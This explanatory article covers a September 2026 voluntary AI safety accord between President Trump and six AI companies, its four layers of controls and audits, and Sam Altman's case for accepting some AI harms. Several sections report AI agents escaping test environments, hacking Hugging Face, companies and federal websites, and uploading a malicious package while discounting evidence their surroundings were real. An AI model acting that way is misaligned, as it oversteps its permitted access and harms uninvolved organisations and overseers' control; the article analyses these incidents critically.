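# The voluntary AI safety pact between President Trump and the AI industry (the White House Accord on Super Intelligence)

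## What was signed on 29 September 2026 and what led to it

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which press reports also call the pact, is a one-page voluntary agreement on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump and leaders of six American technology companies signed it at the White House on 29 September 2026. Each company promised to put four layers of checks on its own AI systems, but the text sets no penalty for breaking the promise. "Super intelligence" in the title is the Trump administration's name for AI of any kind. Researchers use "superintelligence" more narrowly, to mean AI far beyond human ability.

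Most of the companies that signed build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest models behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. A model works as an agent when it not only answers questions but also carries out tasks on computers, such as running programs or logging in to a website. Agents are relevant to the accord because several broke into outside computer systems in the summer of 2026 while their makers were testing them.

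### Who signed and who only came to lunch

The signing took place around a lunch that Trump hosted for technology executives and senior officials. Six of his guests signed with him, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

| Company | Who signed | Main part in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Claude models |
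| Google | Sundar Pichai, chief executive | Gemini models |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive | Muse models |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang, chief executive | Chips that train and run AI models |
| OpenAI | Greg Brockman, president | GPT models and ChatGPT |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk, founder of xAI | Grok models |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not sign. *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) reported that morning that he was in San Francisco for the company's annual conference and that Brockman went to Washington. Brockman and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to the Reuters story *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

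The guest list was much longer than the list of signatories. Isenstadt and Curi counted 31 people who had accepted invitations, including Vice President JD Vance, the heads of the chipmakers AMD, Broadcom and Micron, and several investors. Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’* that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended, but neither company signed. Their absence from the signatories is notable because both companies develop AI models and rent out the computing power that other companies use to train and run theirs. Trump described the signatories as a large group of AI leaders, although there were only six.

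After lunch, Trump walked out to the White House driveway with House Speaker Mike Johnson and the executives and took questions for about half an hour. Kinnard (2026), in *'We can't stifle it'*, noted that afternoon that the details of the accord were not yet available. Trump called it "almost like a constitution" and "morally binding", and told reporters that the industry agreed on self-regulation. He added that "we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI". Later that day he posted the text on Truth Social, his social media site.

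The people standing behind Trump described the accord differently. Zuckerberg called it a start, "an accord that the whole industry could come to". Amodei also called it a start, but told reporters that the technology has "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, seemed to consider the matter more settled. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks announced on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

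### The break-ins

The series of incidents that led to the lunch became public in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers store and share AI models. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability in a closed environment with limited internet access, intended to contain whatever they tried. According to the German broadcaster DW, which quoted OpenAI's blog post, an agent escaped that environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Altman called it "a significant security incident".

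By the end of July OpenAI had found that the incident involved more outside organisations than the first disclosure suggested, according to *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) by ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cybersecurity team. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased experimental model. Besides Hugging Face, they had entered customers' computing environments at other AI infrastructure companies.

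Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic then disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems, also during cybersecurity tests. It reviewed them in its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, from which programmers download shared code. Anthropic blamed the incidents only partly on the misconfiguration. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. UK government testers reported a separate incident.

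OpenAI's agent got through a barrier that its makers believed would hold, whereas Anthropic's models had no working barrier. Checking the network settings carefully beforehand might have prevented Anthropic's failure. In both cases, the models continued attacking once they were out, and their targets were real organisations that had not agreed to take part in a test.

Two more companies, Meta and Google, confirmed such cases. CNN reported Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google's model hacked three companies, according to The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). By the end of September, four of the six companies that signed the accord had acknowledged that their models had entered other people's systems.

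### September: the slowdown call, the voters and a state dinner

Earlier in September Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing AI development, called on the leading AI companies to do so. Kinnard reports that Musk and Altman also wanted to let safety measures catch up, while Huang and Zuckerberg played down the danger of runaway AI and stressed that each company is responsible for the safety of its own products.

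These positions lead to different policies. If capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to control them, a company gains little by being careful alone, because its rivals will carry on. Getting them to slow down too takes an agreement on pace or a law. Each company can deal with the problem in-house if it is one of ordinary product safety. The accord is much closer to Huang and Zuckerberg's view, since each company checks itself and none promises to slow down.

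Voters leaned towards Amodei's side. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% said that slowing AI development would be good. Midterm elections for Congress were due on 3 November, and Republicans also faced objections from communities across the country to the data centres that companies were building to train and run their models. According to The News International's *Tech CEOs meet Trump as AI slowdown calls intensify* (2026), Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, told CNBC on the day of the lunch that technology leaders share responsibility for AI's known dangers and that the public will not accept separate rules for their industry.

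The idea for the accord came out of the state dinner that Trump gave for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, on Thursday 24 September. The News International's *Inside Trump's Xi dinner* (2026) lists Altman, Bezos, Huang, Musk, Pichai and Zuckerberg among the guests. Zuckerberg sat next to Speaker Johnson, and *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the accord to their conversation. Zuckerberg then talked to Huang about principles that the executives could take to their next meeting with Trump, and sent round a draft before the lunch. Huang gathered support for it among the guests.

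Gold relied on a source familiar with the matter, and two more people confirmed the account. Five people who knew about the meeting then told Politico much the same, and two of them said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. All the sources were anonymous and Meta declined to comment to Politico, but two newsrooms reported the same story, so it is probably right in outline. If so, one of the six companies wrote the first draft of the promises for all six, and the two executives who did most to bring about the accord were the two whom Kinnard singles out for playing down the risk.

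On 25 September, while the draft was circulating, The New York Times reported another incident, in which OpenAI's systems had targeted federal websites without the company's knowledge. The Irish Times also ran the story, as *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026). The sites belonged to the Commerce Department, the Education Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. The agents did this during testing, according to *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* (Moon, 2026).

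"Infiltrated" is a strong word for what happened at some of these sites. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* that the agents accessed data from the SEC and the Census Bureau, part of the Commerce Department, but only attempted to hack the Education Department. They targeted the department's office for civil rights, which handles discrimination complaints, according to the Associated Press story in Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026).

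How long the agents went unnoticed is arguably more troubling than how much they took. In July OpenAI had detected an escape and told the public about it, but this time the company did not notice when its agents approached three arms of the federal government. Altman conceded that OpenAI had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing incidents. Former officials had already warned in August that autonomous agents might stray into government systems.

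OpenAI later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training of its most capable models on 20 September. On 28 September it postponed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model," Altman told CNBC the next day. When he was halfway through his conference speech that day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. Anthropic's prospectus for selling shares to the public had also leaked. In it, the company described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

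### What else Trump announced that day

On the morning before his lunch with the executives, Trump unveiled America.gov, an AI chatbot that helps people navigate government services. He also promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI, which he expects to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. That ruled out limits on the technology, so any agreement reached at the lunch would have to leave the pace of development alone.

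Later he signed an executive order, The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal departments and agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The White House argued that the old name understates the technology, because AI no longer just imitates or automates pieces of human intelligence. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the definition of Super Intelligence, which is the same one federal law already uses for artificial intelligence. It covers machine-based systems, which would include spam filters, that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people have set.

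An executive order cannot rewrite a statute, so the laws still refer to artificial intelligence. Trump called on Congress to change them. He also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The new name has only partly caught on. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered his state's agencies to keep the old term. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted in early December that Congress would not adopt the new one either, except for a frontier model that is close to superintelligence in the usual sense. Giella found both terms side by side on the websites of the State and Energy Departments, although Trump has called people who still use the old one "the enemy". On 4 December he defended the name again and conceded that the technology "might be too super" at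 times.

The promises about data centres were less specific. Trump told reporters that the executives had agreed to win over communities near their data centres by giving more money to local schools or trying to reduce energy costs. Residents had complained above all about electricity demand and rising utility bills. He spoke of "massive contributions to communities" and predicted that data centres would become "very popular". He suggested that the companies would have to build overseas if the opposition continued. In the remarks that the Associated Press and Reuters reported, he named no sums or dates and did not say which company would pay for what, so his account contains little that a town could later hold a company to.

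Trump gave competition with China as his reason for leaving AI development alone. He described AI as a race between the two countries with no "second place" and said that the United States was "leading by a lot". During Xi's visit the week before, the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, but Trump did not want to go much further. "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," he said.

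The two parts of this argument are in tension. If the winner takes everything and the race is close, even a short delay could be very damaging, and the case against slowing down is serious. But if a country leads by a lot, its companies could pause training their most capable models for a week or two over safety concerns, as OpenAI was doing that day, and still be ahead when they resumed. A country with a large lead is also well placed to negotiate shared limits with a rival, since the rival has more to gain from a slower race. Trump drew the opposite conclusion from the lead, and the accord does not require a slowdown, because a company can put all four layers of checks in place without one.

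## What the accord asks of each company

The accord Trump posted on Truth Social is two pages long, and one page holds only the signatures, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and some writers call it that, including Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The fullest account of the wording is webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI that follows the document in order.

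The accord opens with the signatories' belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" and in a way that earns the trust of customers and the public. Companies that train and deploy frontier models therefore need robust processes for resolving issues promptly. This opening reflects the view Huang and Zuckerberg took in September's argument over a slowdown. Trump also signed, but "we" in the document means the companies, and neither webindia123 nor Mascellino reports that it gives the government any task.

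### The four layers

Most of the text describes "four layers of controls and audits" for each company to put in place.

| Layer | Who acts | What they examine or receive | What they produce | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The teams that run the controls | The company's models, during training and deployment | Monitoring of the models, and barriers against unintended hacking | The board committee, through reports |
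| Internal review team | A team inside the company | The controls, monitoring and detection | Checks that these work, and fixes where they do not | The board committee |
| External auditor or evaluator | An outside body | The same controls, monitoring and detection | An independent assessment of whether they work | The board committee |
| Board committee | An independent committee of directors | Reports from all of the above | Oversight, and assurance that the company fixes what they find | Nobody named |

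American public companies check their accounts in much the same way. Staff run controls over the money, internal auditors test those controls, an outside accounting firm audits the results, and an audit committee of the board hears from all of them. The design is attractive because nobody approves their own work. But financial auditing also depends on two things the accord lacks: accounting and auditing rules written by bodies outside the company, and an auditor's opinion that shareholders can read in the annual report.

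The internal controls matter most, because the other three layers exist to check them. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and their alignment, meaning how far they pursue the goals their makers intended. The accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to watch. A model might help someone break into a power company's network or make a dangerous virus. A company may add other dangers, such as a model's ability to copy itself onto outside computers, but it does not have to.

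The monitoring clause requires companies only to watch for dangerous abilities in their models, not to prevent them. A company could find that its newest model can now explain how to make a nerve agent, record the finding, and still comply. The companies promise an outcome only on hacking, where they say their models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Mascellino connects this promise to the break-ins that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed.

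Under the word "unintended" in that clause, what matters is whether the company wanted the model to do what it did, whereas computer crime law generally depends on whether the system's owner gave permission. A company that deliberately sent an agent into a stranger's server would probably break the law but arguably not this clause. None of the six is likely to do that, but one might give an agent a broad task, such as collecting data from public websites, and later disagree with a website's owner over whether the agent had gone too far.

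Under the second layer, the company empowers an internal team to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and that someone fixes any issues. "Empower" suggests real authority, but the text lists no specific powers, such as a right to read training logs, delay a test or take a concern above the research director. It also doesn't explicitly require the reviewers to be different people from those who run the controls, although the fourth layer implies this by listing the two groups separately.

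For the third layer, a company can choose either an outside auditor or an outside evaluator. An auditor typically inspects procedures and records, while an AI evaluator typically tests the model itself, for example by trying to persuade it to do something its makers forbid. Either one is asked to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended. The text does not define "independent", which matters a good deal when the company chooses its own auditor.

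That assignment doesn't cover whether a company's safeguards are strict enough. Suppose a company builds a filter designed to catch nine in ten requests about biological weapons. An auditor who finds that it does so has to conclude that it is operating as intended. The accord leaves the company to decide whether nine in ten is good enough. A conscientious auditor would raise the question anyway, but the company could fairly reply that it hadn't hired the auditor to assess that.

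Reports from all three groups then go to an independent committee of the board of directors, which oversees the groups and ensures that the company fixes the issues they identify. This is probably the most valuable duty in the accord, because directors can overrule a chief executive who wants to launch on schedule, which staff usually cannot do. It also lets the auditor bypass managers who don't want to hear bad news. But no clause requires the committee to pass anything on to anyone outside the company.

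### How firm the promise is

webindia123 writes that companies "must" implement the accord's four layers, while Mascellino writes that they "should". "Must" appears only in the news agency's paraphrase, not in its quotations, so the accord almost certainly uses "should". In technical standards, "must" normally marks a requirement, while "should" marks a recommendation that a company can set aside for a good reason. Taken alone, then, the four layers are advice about what a responsible AI developer does.

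The end of the document makes the promise firmer. The signatories write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not anyone requires it of them. A signatory that never hired an auditor could hardly defend itself by pointing to the word "should". But it could hire one for a week, show it a handful of documents and maintain that it had kept its word. The accord's weakness lies much more in how loosely it describes what the companies promised than in its use of "should".

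The signatories were more careful about legislation, writing that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps", a line that Rugaber and colleagues also quoted. That wording sets no date and commits nobody to supporting a bill, so a signatory could lobby against every AI proposal in Congress without contradicting it.

The companies did, however, call the controls and audits "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone", which makes it hard for any of them to argue later that the steps are unworkable or useless. A senator could also ask why something so critical should stay optional for Microsoft, Amazon and every other AI developer that did not sign. Binding those companies without their consent would require a law.

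The six companies also agreed to meet regularly and develop updated safety standards and best practices as models become more capable. This may prove important, because auditors could use a standard that all six had agreed on to judge whether a company's controls were strong enough, not just whether they worked as the company had designed them. But the accord does not specify who calls the meetings, how often they take place or whether outsiders may attend, and it does not require a company to follow a standard it voted against.

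Trump described more supervision than the text contains. He told reporters that about ten people would join a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would name someone to oversee the agreement, Rugaber and colleagues reported. Neither the committee nor the overseer appears in the published accounts of the accord's clauses.

### What the text leaves out

In May 2024, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI were among the companies that signed an earlier short voluntary agreement, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). It carried no penalties either. If the accord lacks a clause that these companies accepted in Seoul, the reason cannot be that the accord is voluntary.

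The first gap is that the accord applies to frontier models but does not define them. Laws on AI often set a threshold for the computing power used in training, a crude measure but one that outsiders can check. Under the accord, each company decides for itself whether a smaller model, or last year's model with new tools, counts as a frontier model. Under a narrow definition, the chipmaker Nvidia might have few or no models to put through the four layers.

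The accord does not define intended behaviour either, although half of its clauses depend on it. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish long documents on how their models should behave. If all six companies had agreed in the accord to publish such a document, their auditors could have compared the models with it, and customers could have judged whether the intended behaviour was good.

The text also contains no risk threshold. A threshold ties a test result to an action that the company has chosen in advance. A company might decide, for example, not to release any model that can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus until it has a reliable way to block such requests. Deciding in advance helps because the company has not yet spent a fortune on the model or announced a launch date. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*, the companies promised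 in Seoul to set thresholds for severe risks, keep within them, and potentially halt development or deployment if they could not reduce a risk enough.

The accord has no equivalent of that last promise. Its signatories agree to fix issues, but a fix can be anything from correcting one line in a settings file to cancelling a model. The board committee can stop a release, but only because any company's directors can, and the accord does not describe a situation in which they would have to.

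In Seoul, the companies also promised to publish a safety framework, a document setting out how they handle severe risks, before the next summit in France. They promised to be publicly transparent about how they were carrying out the commitments, in a clause that *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) examines. They could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information, but were still to share those details with trusted parties, including their home governments.

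Neither webindia123 nor Mascellino reports any clause in the accord on publishing findings or notifying the government. This fits poorly with the accord's stated aim, because the signatories expect the four layers to reassure customers and the public, as well as the companies, that the models work as they should. A company can get that reassurance from the reports, but a customer who never sees them has to take the company's word, much as before 29 September.

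The accord's only terms on timing are to resolve issues promptly and meet regularly. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the signatories agreed on the first dates with the White House in December.

The accord is stronger than the Seoul commitments in calling for an outside assessment of a company's controls, with a committee of directors to receive it. Such an assessment could reveal a badly run company whose models had so far behaved well. The Seoul companies promised internal and external red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses, but red-teamers can show that a model is dangerous without learning how the company supervises it. The Seoul text also has some loose wording, since it qualifies several promises with "as appropriate". Even at the time, AI Safety Newsletter considered commitments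 like these useful as one part of "defense in depth", meaning several imperfect barriers layered together, but insufficient alone.

### An invented case

To see how the layers would work together, suppose a signatory company is testing how well an unreleased agent can hack. The testers tell it to break into a dummy server, but a wrong network setting has left the test computer connected to the internet. During the night, the agent gets into the systems of a small freight firm and copies a list of passwords.

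The accord may not cover a test, because the monitoring clause mentions only training and deployment. But the hacking promise does not seem to have that limit, and the company clearly did not intend its agent to enter the freight firm's systems. So on a fair reading the company has failed to keep its promise under the first layer, though no particular consequence follows.

In the morning, the staff who run the controls notice strange traffic in the logs. They should have a process for resolving issues promptly, and they cut the agent's connection. They also report to the board committee, but the accord does not specify what the report must contain or when it is due. They would satisfy the text by calling the committee's chair within the hour, or by including one line about "an anomaly during testing" in a summary three months later.

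The internal review team then has to find out why the controls failed and make sure someone fixes the problem. It quickly finds the wrong network setting. It should also ask why the agent carried on when the files obviously belonged to a real business. Anthropic's own incidents involved both kinds of fault. But a review team with a launch three weeks away might well decide that the network setting was the only problem, fix it and close the case. The accord includes no test for telling a complete fix from a partial one.

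No clause requires the company to report such an incident to its external auditor, so the auditor might learn of it only at the next assessment, and only if the company opens the relevant logs. An auditor who did find it would have strong evidence that a control had failed, and would report this to the board committee.

The directors must now ensure that the company fixes the issue. They might postpone the model's release and order more training, or accept the corrected setting as enough. The accord would allow either decision.

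The freight firm still does not know that a stranger has its passwords, and the accord does not require anyone to tell the firm, the FBI, the public or the other five signatories. The company could raise the matter at the signatories' next meeting. Other laws might require it to notify the firm, depending on what the agent took and where the firm is based. If none do, the firm will find out only if the company chooses to tell it or its own staff notice the intrusion. OpenAI was slow to disclose its own incidents, which suggests that this could take a long time.

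### Vague language and room for innovation

Alex Pascal, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, complained that the accord's language is vague. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw the vagueness as an advantage because it leaves room for innovation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation usually wary of regulation, welcomed the framework as in many ways a positive step but found that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

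A good argument supports Narayanan's view. Methods for controlling AI models are new and change within months. If the signatories had named a particular monitoring technique in September 2026, they might have tied themselves to one that a newer model could evade by the spring. Exact rules also tempt companies to do only what the rules literally require. And a one-page document that has to suit both a chipmaker and chatbot makers will inevitably be general.

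But this argument covers only some of the gaps. It supports leaving open how a company monitors its models. Requiring the company to warn the owner of a system that its agent has broken into, within a set number of days, would not restrict anyone's choice of technique, so the argument does not support leaving that duty or its deadline open. The Seoul signatories had already combined flexibility with openness. They kept the right to change their methods as the science developed, and *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* has them explain such changes, with their reasons, in public updates.

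## Sam Altman's case for accepting some harms from AI

The accord leaves each company to decide how much harm from its models is too much. Within a week of the signing, Sam Altman addressed that question on *Decoded*, a new Politico podcast. The interviewer had asked where OpenAI's view of new AI rules differs from that of Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Altman replied that AI's benefits, and "people having the agency", make it worth accepting "some bad things happening", according to the Fortune article *Sam Altman says the world must accept AI's 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). "Agency" here seems to mean people's power to decide and act for themselves.

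Altman would turn down a guarantee against scams, major hacks and other misuse if it meant severe limits on access to AI. He expects people to do "orders of magnitude, more good stuff than bad stuff" with it. He said AI developers should accept "bounded risks" and "risks that we understand", but not "the really catastrophic risk". Catastrophic risk usually means possible harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or humans losing control of AI.

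Fortune's headline quoted Altman as saying that the world "has to accept some 'bad things'" as the industry signs on to Trump's pact. That is broader than what he said, because it omits his exception for catastrophes, which appears only further down in the article. The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* (Forster, 2026) was harsher, calling the message "chilling". The word suits Fortune's headline better than Altman's remark, since most people already tolerate some fraud in order to have telephones and online banking.

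Fortune linked Altman's remark to the accord by noting that Greg Brockman had signed it for OpenAI the week before. It also noted that the accord falls short of the regulator Amodei has proposed. Altman was answering a question about Anthropic, not defending the accord. His remark is still relevant to it, because anyone who accepts some harms and refuses others has to draw a line between them, and the accord contains no risk threshold.

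### How far apart OpenAI and Anthropic are

Altman told Politico that there was "a lot of daylight" between OpenAI and Anthropic on regulation, Kanchwala reported in *Some Harm Is an Acceptable Price for AI's Benefits*. He said some people think AI is so dangerous that a single lab should hold it and share the gains. He understood that view but called it "a completely unacceptable trade-off", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company's proposed rules apply only to frontier models.

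That answer removes much of the contrast. Rules for the few companies that build the most capable models would not give AI to one lab, and they would leave most everyday uses alone. The two chief executives had also agreed on much in September. Altman backed Amodei's call for a slowdown the day it appeared, and he supported safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, as Kanchwala reported in *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. Altman warned then about losing control of powerful systems and about a few organisations holding too much of the power that AI brings.

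Altman has held this position for some time. In a 2025 interview with Tucker Carlson, he said he wanted ChatGPT to treat adult users "like adults" but would not let it help anyone build biological weapons (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026, he predicted in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) that AI would give people far more capability than steam engines or electricity did. By August he was worried that the fear of losing control of AI could lead to a handful of people controlling it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*.

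### The argument in four steps

Altman was speaking off the cuff, but his remarks amount to an argument:

1. Preventing every hack, scam and other misuse would require severe limits on who can use AI.
2. Such limits would cost people AI's benefits and some of their agency.
3. People will do far more good than harm with AI.
4. So the world should tolerate some hacks, scams and misuse, though not a catastrophe.

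Altman's claim about prevention is probably true. A model that can write a polite payment reminder can also write a fake invoice, and the two requests may look identical. Hardly anyone asks for zero scams, though. Banks stop a lot of fraud without closing everyone's account, and an AI company can check who is asking before it provides advanced hacking help, or cut off a customer who keeps abusing the model. These measures reduce harm and inconvenience most users very little. Altman's argument is a sound objection to demanding perfect safety, but it gives companies and legislators no way to decide how much harm to allow.

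Altman's argument also doesn't fit the break-ins of summer 2026, which happened while companies were testing their own models. The public hadn't misused anything, so tighter limits on public access would not have helped. No one gained agency from an OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face, either. Saving companies the time and money needed to prevent more break-ins is a much weaker reason to tolerate harm than protecting the freedom of ordinary users.

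Altman's worry about concentrated power is the best part of his case. If only a few approved organisations could use the strongest models, they would have a large advantage over everyone else and might not give it up. OpenAI has a financial interest in this argument because it sells access, but that does not make the argument wrong. Wide access does not give the public control, though, since a ChatGPT subscriber has no say in which model OpenAI trains next or how carefully it tests that model. Altman has at times accepted this. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reports that in 2023 he, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted the limits on the most powerful systems to be decided democratically.

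Altman's claim that good uses of AI will outnumber bad ones doesn't account for how much each use matters. A million tidier emails might not make up for one attack that shuts down a hospital's computers. The claim also leaves out what models do without anyone asking them to. Altman may well be right that the total good is larger, but he stated this as an expectation, and the ratio could change as models become more capable.

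### Who pays

Even if AI's benefits far exceed its harms overall, the people who gain and the people who lose are often different. A company that sells an AI service earns revenue and its customers save time, while a retired teacher who has never used a chatbot may lose her savings to a scammer who uses AI to imitate her grandson's voice. She did not agree to run that risk, just as Hugging Face did not agree to take part in OpenAI's test.

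Societies impose some risks on people who never individually consented to them. Cars kill pedestrians, and few people want to ban cars. But drivers need licences and, in most places, insurance, so an injured pedestrian can usually claim compensation. If AI's benefits are orders of magnitude larger than its ordinary harms, the industry could compensate the victims and still have most of the gain left. Altman's case would be much stronger if it included a compensation scheme. The accord does not even require a company to tell a system's owner when the company's AI agent has entered that system.

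People who will bear a risk can also consent to it through elected representatives, who weigh it on their behalf. Congress had not passed a law on AI when Altman spoke, and most respondents in September's Reuters/Ipsos poll thought slowing AI development would be good.

### Knowing that a risk is bounded

A risk is "bounded" if even the worst outcome is limited, and "understood" if people know how the harm happens and roughly how often. A risk can be understood without being bounded. Engineers understand quite well how a large dam can fail, but the flood could still kill thousands. With a new AI agent, the harm seen so far is usually small, but nobody can say with confidence how large it could become.

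In OpenAI's July incident, for example, a closed test environment failed. The company's staff had expected it to hold, so before the test they could reasonably have described the risk as bounded.

The known damage fell far short of a catastrophe, and OpenAI found the escape, disclosed it and tightened its procedures. Industries often learn about safety this way, but the method works only while each failure is small enough to recover from. In early September, Altman told Axios that "much, much, much more capable models" were coming soon and that they would be "sobering for everybody" (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). Measurement may not keep up with them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from the nonprofit evaluator METR, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.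 Because the models keep changing and are harder to measure, a limit that held for last year's model is weak evidence about the next one.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on Altman's exception for catastrophes. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that AI brings the world benefits worth 100 units a year, that hacks, scams and other ordinary harms cost 5, and that a catastrophe would cost 100,000. If *p* is the chance of a catastrophe in a given year, the expected balance for that year is:

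100 − 5 − (100,000 × *p*)

The balance reaches zero when *p* is 95 divided by 100,000, which is 0.095%, or about one chance in 1,050.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected cost of catastrophe | Balance for the year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1 | +94 |
| 0.01% | 10 | +85 |
| 0.095% | 95 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 100 | −5 |
| 1% | 1,000 | −905 |

Doubling the ordinary harms from 5 to 10 lowers the break-even chance of catastrophe only slightly, from 0.095% to 0.09%. But raising the chance of catastrophe from 0.01% to 1% turns a gain into a large loss. Two people could therefore agree with Altman about scams and still reach opposite conclusions about AI, if one puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at one in 10,000 and the other at one in 100.

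A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* thought that the two camps in the wider dispute disagree mainly about how hard extreme accidents are to prevent, and that their values are not irreconcilable. In that interview, Altman described the bad case as "lights out for all of us", so he and his critics seem to agree on how bad it would be.

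Even when the balance is positive, a safeguard may still be worth adding. Suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.05%, which gives a balance of +45. A rule that delays new models might cut the benefits from 100 to 90 and halve the chance of catastrophe to 0.025%. The balance would then be 90 − 5 − 25, or +60, so the rule would leave the world better off even though AI was worth having without it. A regulator needs to know how much risk a particular measure removes relative to the benefits it gives up, which a comparison of AI's total benefits and total harms doesn't show.

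### Why some people reject such sums

One moral objection draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who complained that adding up gains and losses across a society ignores that its members are separate people. On this view, convenience for any number of strangers cannot make up for the retired teacher's lost savings. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September made a related complaint when he warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Many people think it is wrong to risk others' lives without asking them, even if the odds are good.

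Others object to assigning any number to the harm of a catastrophe. A society can recover from a bad year of fraud, but if humanity died out, nobody would be left to enjoy later gains. Counting extinction as a finite harm of 100,000 seems arbitrary, and counting it as infinite makes the calculation useless, because even the tiniest chance of it would then outweigh every possible benefit.

A more practical objection is that *p* is hard to estimate. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire because houses burn down every year, but there is no record of AI catastrophes. The choice of *p* largely determines the result, and an AI company has an obvious reason to choose a low value. This seems the most damaging objection to using the calculation to guide policy. The trade-off remains, though, because a government that sets no limits still accepts some chance of catastrophe. The objection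 does favour rules that don't need an exact figure, such as stopping when people can no longer monitor what a model does. Altman and Brockman proposed something like this two months later.

### "Much better than nothing"

Altman spoke about the accord more directly in a Vanity Fair interview recorded on 2 October. The interviewer, Mark Guiducci, reminded him that he had wanted governments to step up and asked whether the accord fell short. Altman called it "a good start" and "much better than nothing", and said more would be needed over time (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start*). He conceded that in some sense it "has no real power", but thought such agreements carry social force because people can point to them. Vanity Fair disclosed on air that its parent company, Condé Nast, has a content deal with OpenAI.

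In an earlier conversation with Guiducci, on 11 September, Altman said that the power of private companies should have limits. He thought the United States and China could agree on shared safety standards, with a way for each to check the other's compliance. He also said that AI companies would need exemptions from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, before they could discuss slowing down together. The published accord contains no such exemption.

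### The proposal to limit how capable AI becomes

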